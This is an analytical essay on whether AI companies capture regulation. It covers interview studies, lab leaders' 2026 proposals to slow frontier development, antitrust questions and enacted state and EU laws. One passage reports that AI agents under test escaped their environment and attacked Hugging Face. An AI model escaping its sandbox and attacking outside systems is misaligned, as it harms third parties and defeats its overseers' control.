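Most people who spoke of capture in 2023 meant, as Andreessen did, that big companies would use heavy rules to keep out small ones. The idea persists at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's theory. Most academic work has not supported this view, starting with the 17 interviews that Wei and his colleagues held in January and February 2024. Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $5 million audit would add half a percent. The other thought companies had no reason to protect a market in which they were not yet making money, but that argument no longer holds.

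The interviewees were also asked how companies influence policy. The counts come from Wei and colleagues.

| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion towards some problems, standards or remedies | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, and meet officials at private events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whose work suits them | 10 |
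| Information management | Choose what officials find out | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda without lying. Several interviewees thought companies had set the terms of debate by publishing voluntary safety policies, which legislators then used as a starting point. Disclosure laws that require companies to write and publish such policies fit this account.

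These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up as important. They don't measure how well it works. Wei showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. He chose people partly through referrals, and he interviewed them before the fight over S.B. 1047 began. That timing helps the study in one respect, because the interviewees' main worry, weak rules or none, was in effect a forecast that most companies' conduct matched over the next two years. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

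Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract is on Longterm Wiki, goes against this trend. It argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture, because powerful organisations could use them to enrich themselves unjustly, and it reviews proposals for preventing this. Its concern is closer to Andreessen's than to that of Wei's interviewees. The argument is about what could happen, so the companies' behaviour on S.B. 1047 does not refute it. It would become more pressing if a legislature passed a strict law with a low threshold.

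Yew and Judge look at technology instead of lobbying, using a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 when writing about file-sharing software. Some designs help a company avoid an existing law, and others help it get a more favourable one in future. Yew and Judge put safety testing, alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) and open-weight releases in the second group. Companies present these as protection for the public, but they can also persuade legislators that voluntary standards are enough. Yew and Judge's examples include Amodei's remark about S.B. 1047 and OpenAI's 2023 advice that the government concentrate on improving testing methods, which OpenAI also called "nascent".

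Yew and Judge are careful not to claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. But they reason from selected examples and do not trace any law that a technique changed. Companies were also not alone in doubting the tests, since Marcus had told senators in 2023 that some of the necessary tools did not exist. Whether companies stop objecting once the tests improve would be useful evidence.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count instances of influence. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and used the list to label 100 news articles, 25 from a discussion forum for researchers and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about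 red tape in 15 percent.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, probably because the researchers had collected the first group with capture in mind. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they agreed exactly on 21 and had no label in common on 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so the final figures depend on the judgement of a small team that regards capture as an emergency. The paper also wrongly describes a single super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg; Meta's super PACs were separate. Birhane and her colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

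Their list also makes some findings more likely than others. It has several labels for resisting rules, such as "playing victim" and "undermining risks", but none for requesting a strict rule to burden smaller rivals. "Standard setting via monopoly" comes closest. The list also has no label for sincerely supporting a good law. So the study can show that reporters often described companies resisting regulation, but not that companies resist regulation more often than they seek an advantage from it.

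All four studies face a problem that Carpenter and Moss identified, that nobody can prove capture without first saying what the public interest is. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Nearly all wanted it to prevent harm, but some also wanted innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. Someone who puts innovation first could see no capture in the defeat of S.B. 1047.

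## 2026: calls to slow development and the charge of a cartel

Most of the large AI companies spent 2024 and 2025 opposing binding rules or asking for milder ones. In the summer of 2026 the heads of three laboratories asked for binding rules, and by the autumn some of them wanted the whole industry to slow down. Their proposals were more detailed than the requests executives made in 2023, so it is easier to work out who would gain from them.

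### Three plans in five weeks

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI between June and mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

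They disagreed about how much power Washington should have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would check every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for failing these tests.

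In 2024 Amodei argued that the science of testing was too young for detailed rules. In 2026 he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough. He would be expected to change his position this way if his earlier objection was sincere, but a company that had become rich enough to afford the tests might do the same. He also listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, although his co-founder Jack Clark had criticised the bill in 2025.

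The details were less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reported that Anthropic's draft framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, also called for "surgical" preemption, which would leave states free to regulate only what the federal safety law did not cover. The federal law would presumably cover incident reporting, so it could have replaced New York's 72 hours with 15 days. However, the framework required evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer and proposed a system for assigning them, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

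OpenAI's plan gave the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, in the Los Angeles Times, objected that nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. It compared OpenAI's choice with that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive, who asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under an underfunded regulator instead of an aggressive one. A company's choice of regulator is a useful clue to its motives, because a weak regulator can make a strict law ineffective. But consortium membership is weak evidence that the companies control CAISI, and Congress could give CAISI more money and staff.

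### The September essay and its endorsers

On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

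The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

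Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", and Hassabis endorsed a version of the plan. The best-known dissenter was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. Parekh (2026) noted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Huang had spoken against the idea two days before the essay came out.

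Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applied Yandle's theory and said that in this case the preacher and the bootlegger were the same person. It accused Amodei of wanting to raise his rivals' costs by having the state impose his evaluators on them, and of proposing a cartel of the largest American firms. If the proposal hurt Anthropic's main rivals, they should have objected, but they endorsed it. A cartel would benefit all its members and hurt their customers and suppliers, so the quick endorsements and Nvidia's dissent fit the second accusation better. But they also fit a sincere, shared fear, so they don't prove it.

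Il Foglio also pointed out that Amodei had not explained how he got from one incident, in a test with safeguards deliberately switched off, to his forecast of enormous damage. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but the incident is still evidence that agents can do things their developer did not authorise.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of the diagnosis but objected to its coming from Anthropic. He observed that the company was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a possible $30 trillion market. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei's evaluators would differ from bank inspectors because the government can punish a bank that fails an inspection.

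### A voluntary accord and a federal bargain

On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that was milder than what Amodei had asked for. They agreed to strengthen internal controls, have an internal team check that their products work as intended, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the accord included no government oversight, and quoted Gary Marcus's summary: "We agree not to be regulated".

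The accord gives little support to the cartel theory, since nothing in that list limits how fast anyone may develop AI. It is better evidence of weakening capture, because a voluntary agreement can reduce the pressure for a law. Huang, who opposed slowing down, readily signed the accord.

In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted the Great American AI Act, which is nearly 300 pages long. Leicht explains in *The Flood* that the bill would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce and give CAISI more money. In return, it would preempt many state laws on AI development, as the industry had wanted for years.

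Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption without mentioning the draft's safety provisions. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups expected a better offer later. The groups had also fought the 2025 moratorium alongside child-safety campaigners and labour unions, many of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI.

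The dispute resembles the one over the tobacco law of 2009, when health groups disagreed about whether a flawed federal law was better than waiting. This time the Baptists mostly chose to wait. If the bill had passed, a company could have gained from it despite its new duties, because one set of federal rules would have replaced many state ones.

### The proposals of 30 November

In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei listed five elements that a federal law should contain: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the text in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and supports the first three elements without reservation. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, whose members had criticised case-by-case approval.

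The limit on self-improvement is a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one and researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 60 days, and each makes research 10 percent faster than the last. With a 60-day wait, the laboratory would always be one model behind and would work about 9 percent more slowly. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would make the laboratory work half as fast. The rule slows research most when self-improvement is fastest, which is why Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

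Two estimates suggest that a waiting period would delay advanced AI by only a few months, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September slowing down would provide. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Lifland found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

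Whether the wait would protect the leading company depends on what a new model is compared with. The passage Lifland quotes applies the wait to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" but does not specify the baseline. If the baseline is the best model anywhere, only the leader has to wait and its rivals can catch up. If it is the company's own previous model, every frontier developer has to wait and the leader keeps its lead.

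Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevented arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agreed, but thought the science of risk assessment was too weak to prevent disputes over individual decisions. He preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and wanted them to pause that research while the United States negotiated with China. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

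OpenAI proposed to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives a one-in-eight chance to the word that comes next has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Companies can compare scores only if they test on the same text, so whoever chose the text would have some influence over who reached a threshold first.

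OpenAI also decided to publish its own perplexity scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Yandle's worry about regulatory sandboxes partly applies here, because rivals can see from the published scores how far a company has progressed, although the public can see this too.

Hassabis proposed less that day. VandeHei and Allen report that he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

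### Why slowing down together may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices or restrict output as illegal without asking whether it was reasonable. If three laboratories agreed not to release better models before March, their customers would have to use worse models for longer, and each company could charge more for its current model because no rival would be about to release a better one.

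A concern for safety is a weak defence against a charge of collusion. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Competitors may, however, campaign together for a law. In 1961 the Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by jointly seeking laws that would hurt truckers. So AI companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all down, but they take a legal risk if they agree to slow down while they wait for it.

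Before September, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's September essay as a request for an antitrust waiver. Amodei's wording, as quoted in Townhall, was softer. He wrote that it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

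The case for an exemption rests on the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Amodei added that laws take time to pass while AI advances quickly, so the companies should set standards themselves in the meantime. Embedded evaluators would let each company check that the others were keeping their word.

That last feature is also the best argument against an exemption. Cartels often collapse because their members secretly cheat, and inspectors with access to every member could catch cheating in a cartel as well as in a safety agreement. In the earlier example of two companies that rush, the same restriction was either a cartel or a public good, depending on how much harm rushing did. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks. If Congress did grant an exemption, it could reduce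 the danger by sending officials to every meeting, publishing the minutes, forbidding any discussion of prices or customers, and setting an expiry date.

Sacks answered the September essay by telling the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The accusation fits that essay better than the November one, because a waiting period imposed by Congress needs no agreement between competitors and so no antitrust exemption. The waiting period could still enrich the companies, but that would be regulatory capture, the term Sacks used in November.

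### Fixed costs, liability and the companies' replies

Sacks argued in November that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules, especially "when their product is a single model family", but that the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. If testing a model cost $2 million, a laboratory with one main model would pay $2 million, while a small company that adapted 50 models for different customers would pay $100 million. Sacks is right about small models if the law covers them. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so the objection mostly does not apply to them as written, but it would become serious if Congress set a low threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates do worry about small models, because people can download and change them.

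Anthropic's own spending gives the first part some support. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 40 percent for one with sales of $500 million, the threshold at which S.B. 53 applies. A smaller developer would need fewer evaluators, so the real difference would be narrower, but some of the cost would not shrink with size.

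Critics such as Townhall add that a large company should prefer audits to liability. If an audit costs $10 million a year and a company can expect to pay victims 1 percent of its sales, a company with sales of $10 billion would pay $10 million for the audit or $100 million in liability. A start-up with sales of $20 million would prefer liability, because it would pay $200,000 instead of spending half its revenue on the audit.

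In November Amodei asked for both legislation and liability. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", he wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But he asked only for a negligence rule, while the product liability that Sacks prefers can be strict.

An X post defending Anthropic, which The Code archived, claims the company tries hard to write proposals that slow frontier developers while "advantaging smaller competitors". It cites the exemptions in S.B. 53 and says Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in S.B. 1047. It adds that the company's preferred version of pacing would hold back the best models without constraining those catching up.

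That version would undermine part of Townhall's argument if Congress followed it. The column claims that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the gap will close unless Washington preserves it. A rule that slowed only the leaders would help close the gap. But an approval process that also covered Meta could preserve it, particularly if regulators thought that models anyone can download needed stronger safeguards. The post does not address that case.

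### Do Anthropic's investors fund the Baptists?

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, said he had left Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI. The Townhall column used the episode to argue that Anthropic's owners also fund the movement to regulate it. If so, this would resemble Shogren's model, in which bootleggers subsidise Baptists.

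The conservative commentator Erick Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had produced nearly all of the text of his column. The column cites no grant records or share registers, so each connection it describes needs checking.

- Dustin Moskovitz, according to the column, led Anthropic's first large funding round. This is wrong. Anthropic's announcement of the round in May 2021 named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Both men did invest in the company.
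- Tallinn directs money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the column claims that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belong to people whose groups the fund supports. The fund publishes its grants, but the column does not name the accounts, so readers cannot look them up.
- Moskovitz has supposedly spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". The column gives no source for the figure and does not separate campaigning from research.
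- METR, which tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack, has links to Anthropic that Sacks also mentioned. The American Conservative reported that part of its money came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

The investments are real, but the column's conclusion does not follow from them. Tallinn co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed, so he may have invested in Anthropic because he already feared AI. The campaign also hurt the company it was supposed to help. Coxon was accusing his former employer, among others, and CNBC reported that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors. A donor who cared only about the value of his shares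 would have been foolish to fund the campaign.

The gas industry's gifts to the Sierra Club were different in important ways. Chesapeake's chief executive gave secretly to a campaign against a competing fuel, while the safety groups campaign against the product that Anthropic sells. The groups also don't reliably side with the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked a draft that offered a trade similar to the one in Anthropic's June framework.

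The ties to METR matter because even an honest evaluator can be inclined to trust people close to it, as the experiments on self-serving bias would suggest. Anthropic's June framework called for evaluators without financial ties to the developer, a test Accenture would fail unless payment for the evaluation itself does not count. The framework also proposed that someone other than the developer choose the evaluators, which would answer the critics better than any assurance about METR.

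Leicht expects employees of the AI companies to spend heavily on politics once they can sell their shares. He describes their opinions as ranging from keeping powerful models inside the laboratories to nationalising the companies. Their wealth comes from the industry they want to restrain, so each of them will have mixed motives, and their spending will be harder to classify as a bootlegger's or a Baptist's.

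### What the companies gave up

The announced sacrifices differ a good deal in how much they cost and how easily anyone can check them.

| Action | Claimed cost | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June | "A significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in Amodei's words | He gave the estimate months afterwards |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January | At least six weeks, when rivals are rarely more than a few months apart | Nobody outside the company saw the original date |
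| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next | Two weeks without its best model for research on new capabilities | Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | A "real competitive cost" | It gave no figure |
| Both companies admitted embedded evaluators | Expense and the exposure of trade secrets | thezvi reports that evaluators have less access than employees |

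The first three rows draw on Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of Anthropic's delays. It notes that Anthropic released new versions of its commercial models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown. A delay can also hurt the company much more than it helps the public. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

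Anthropic's share prospectus is the best evidence that the delay happened. The company filed it on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and disclosed that it had decided to put off pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning does not show that investors lost anything, but it would be an odd one to stress if Anthropic expected a slowdown to enrich it.

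Karpf thought a frightened company would have postponed the share sale. Anthropic held it on 19 November, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* called it the biggest initial offering in history. Postponing it would not by itself have made any model safer, but shareholders who bought in expecting growth may make the next delay harder.

Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of Amodei's November essay. But the price was recovering from a fall the week before, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major index. As in the early study of cotton mills, the essay's effect can't be separated from the other causes, so the rise doesn't show how much investors think regulation is worth to Anthropic.

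The companies could gain more than a reputation for caution. The Townhall column puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. A slowdown that applied to everyone could save both companies a lot of money. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed three bills to tighten controls on exports to China, including an 18-month ban on sales of some of Nvidia's advanced chips. Those bills would raise Chinese rivals' costs far more directly than audits would raise American start-ups' costs, though there is also a serious security argument for them.

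A company might also want a law because it dislikes the current arrangement. Parekh writes that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. Leicht calls the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat". The defined process for blocking models that Amodei insists on would protect Anthropic from such surprises. Then the Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made a safety law more likely. Philip Morris had supported FDA regulation in 2001 partly because its managers expected a later Congress to write a harsher law, and Anthropic had similar reasons to offer its own terms first. But in June, five months before the vote, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block models.

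## December 2026: what the enacted rules contain and whom they burden

None of the proposals of 30 November is law. Frontier developers are currently subject to rules from three American states and the European Union, and the texts of those rules state who must comply. California has passed S.B. 53, S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, New York the RAISE Act, and Illinois S.B. 315. The EU's AI Act sets broadly worded duties for general-purpose models, and companies that sign its voluntary code of practice commit to particular ways of meeting them.

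The table is based on the enacted texts of two California laws, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and *SB 813* (2026), on the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and on CSIS for the other three rules. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the start date of S.B. 53, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date of the RAISE Act.

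| Rule | Who has to comply | What they must do | Start, and where developers stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 (California) | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026. Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI opposed it |
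| RAISE Act (New York) | The same two thresholds | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027. Trade groups for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it; Anthropic criticised it, then counted it among the laws it had helped to pass |
| S.B. 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers and their auditors | Much the same as S.B. 53, plus a compulsory outside audit | Approved by June 2026 |
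| S.B. 813 (California) | Auditors that want a state designation | Show expertise and independence, and report every year. No developer has to hire one | 1 January 2027, with criteria due a year later. Fathom, a policy organisation, sponsored it |
| A.B. 1405 (California) | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | Register with the state and stay independent of clients, or face removal from the registry | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
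| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, or that the European AI Office designates | Evaluate models, reduce risks, protect models from theft, report incidents within two to 15 days depending on severity | Supplements the AI Act of June 2024. Most large developers signed, xAI signed one chapter, Meta refused |

### What S.B. 53 requires

Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs must publish a short report for each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, and it may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage,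 in a single incident. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The company writes the framework itself, deciding which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do about them. The law makes it a violation for the company to break its own rules, but the company can loosen them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A laboratory could therefore drop a promise to stop development, as Anthropic did, as long as it published the change and explained why.

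Only companies above the revenue threshold face the civil penalty, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes, while one with sales of $600 million needs about 15 hours. A penalty for a single violation is unlikely to change either company's plans. S.B. 1047's penalties, which rose with the cost of training, would have been far higher.

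### Yandle's clues in the texts

Yandle looked for exemptions for existing firms, mandated methods, harsher rules for newcomers and limits on output. S.B. 53 has no general exemption for companies already in the market. Models on sale before 2026 need no report unless the developer substantially changes them, but this small grandfather clause matters little because the industry replaces its models within months. The revenue threshold reverses Yandle's pattern by placing heavier duties on established companies than on newcomers. The law does not limit how much a company may sell.

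The law also lets developers choose their methods, though their frameworks must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The EU code is more specific and requires outside evaluation unless the model is equivalent to one that evaluators already consider safe, or the company cannot find qualified experts. A company with earlier models would probably find the equivalence exception easier to use than a newcomer would. But industry did not ask for the outside evaluation requirement. CSIS reports that companies complained that it went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

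Yandle mentioned in passing the clue that fits best, which is that a firm has an advantage if it already does what the rule requires. In S.B. 53, the legislature found that the major developers have voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. Developers can also meet the law's reporting duty with a system card, which large laboratories already publish with a new model. This matches the congressional staffer's suggestion that large companies want the law to copy what they do.

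Another reason for the duty in the same findings is that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven leading firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. Any advantage the careful companies gain is therefore largely over other big ones. The bill's official sponsors, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), were three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. They may have settled for existing practice because nothing stricter could pass.

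CSIS also doubts that any one side dictated the shared content of these rules. Many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on both the American bills and the European code. Some of the campaign groups had the same philanthropic funders.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of S.B. 813 that would have had a new state commission write the standards for auditors. The enacted version drops the commission and directs a state agency to draw on existing standards, including the best practices of AI developers, and to convene working groups that include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" as well as AI safety experts. Yandle predicted in 2023 that regulators would prefer this kind of permanent consultation to fixed rules. His fear that rivals would learn each other's secrets seems less justified here, since a group can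 discuss how to test a model without seeing anyone's unreleased product.

### What legislators removed and what they added

Changes made during drafting are better evidence of pressure than the final texts alone. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the successive versions of that bill, and CSIS describes changes to several others.

| Change | Who gained | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act lost their compulsory audits | Large developers | Weakening |
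| The RAISE Act lost its whistleblower protections | Large developers | Weakening |
| A.B. 1405 lost its 12-month bans on auditors working for their clients | Auditors and the companies they audit | Weakening |
| The RAISE Act stopped covering cheap distilled models | Small developers | Weakening, and the opposite of an entry barrier |
| S.B. 813 lost a legal shield for certified developers | People who sue developers | Strengthening |
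| S.B. 53 lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 | The public | Strengthening |

A distilled model is trained on the output of a stronger model, which can make it cheap to build. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing power, probably because of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose inexpensive R1 model had alarmed American officials. An incumbent trying to keep out small rivals would have wanted this clause more than any other in the bill. The final act omits it, though CSIS thinks the reason was technical, since a developer could have avoided the rule by making a small, powerful model in some other way.

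The enacted rules also omit the larger ideas of 2023. California's laws do not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, and CSIS describes the laws of New York and Illinois as similarly light. S.B. 53 creates no strict liability and leaves existing liability law unchanged. The EU's new strict liability rules for defective products are in a separate law from its AI Act. S.B. 53 also bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so companies do not face rules that differ by locality.

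These gaps fit the theory that companies weaken regulation better than the theory that they use it to keep out competitors. Andreessen thought licensing would create a cartel, and no state has enacted a licensing rule. But a missing clause does not prove capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would also have to show that the public interest required the clause. The strongest candidate is the compulsory audit. The expert report that Newsom commissioned promoted outside evaluation, the industry opposed compulsory audits, and legislators in two states removed them. A defender could reply that the report did not settle whether audits should be compulsory, and that S.B. 813 puts the report's advice into effect. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office makes the second claim in its press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which also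 calls the scheme "voluntary".

One part of S.B. 53 would help newcomers. It contains a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that could give researchers and small firms computing power they could not otherwise afford. The plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Who pays at a threshold of $500 million

The earlier example of an incumbent and an entrant showed that a fixed cost favours the larger firm unless the rule exempts the smaller one. The new laws do exempt small firms, which leaves the question of how the cost affects firms just above the threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that S.B. 53's full duties cost a developer $5 million a year in staff, testing and legal advice, and that a compulsory audit like the one in Illinois costs another $10 million.

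| | Leading company | Firm just above the line | Exempt start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $50 billion | $600 million | $100 million |
| Cost without an audit | $5 million (0.01% of sales) | $5 million (0.8%) | 0 |
| Cost with an audit | $15 million (0.03%) | $15 million (2.5%) | 0 |

The firm just above the threshold pays 83 times as much per dollar of sales as the leading company. Its cost is 2.5 percent of sales, which would rarely close a company that can afford to train a frontier model. An evaluation on the scale of Anthropic's contract with Accenture would be a far heavier burden, so the claim that audits protect incumbents depends on whether smaller companies pay less for an audit.

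The threshold could also discourage growth. A company that raises its sales from $495 million to $505 million takes in another $10 million but then owes $15 million, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold for a year. A company whose sales are doubling would cross it within weeks and hardly notice. Large companies cannot qualify for the exemption by putting a laboratory in a small subsidiary, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

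There may be no firm in the middle column yet. CSIS reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, listed only three models above 10²⁶ FLOPs in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that count, S.B. 53 did not apply to Anthropic, which had endorsed it. The list is probably too short, since EconoTimes put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs and outsiders have to estimate the figure for many models. S.B. 53 requires annual advice on whether to update its definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, and the officials who write the advice must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

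The state laws therefore do not burden start-ups. They could burden mid-sized developers, but there may not be any, in which case the laws give incumbents no advantage over small rivals.

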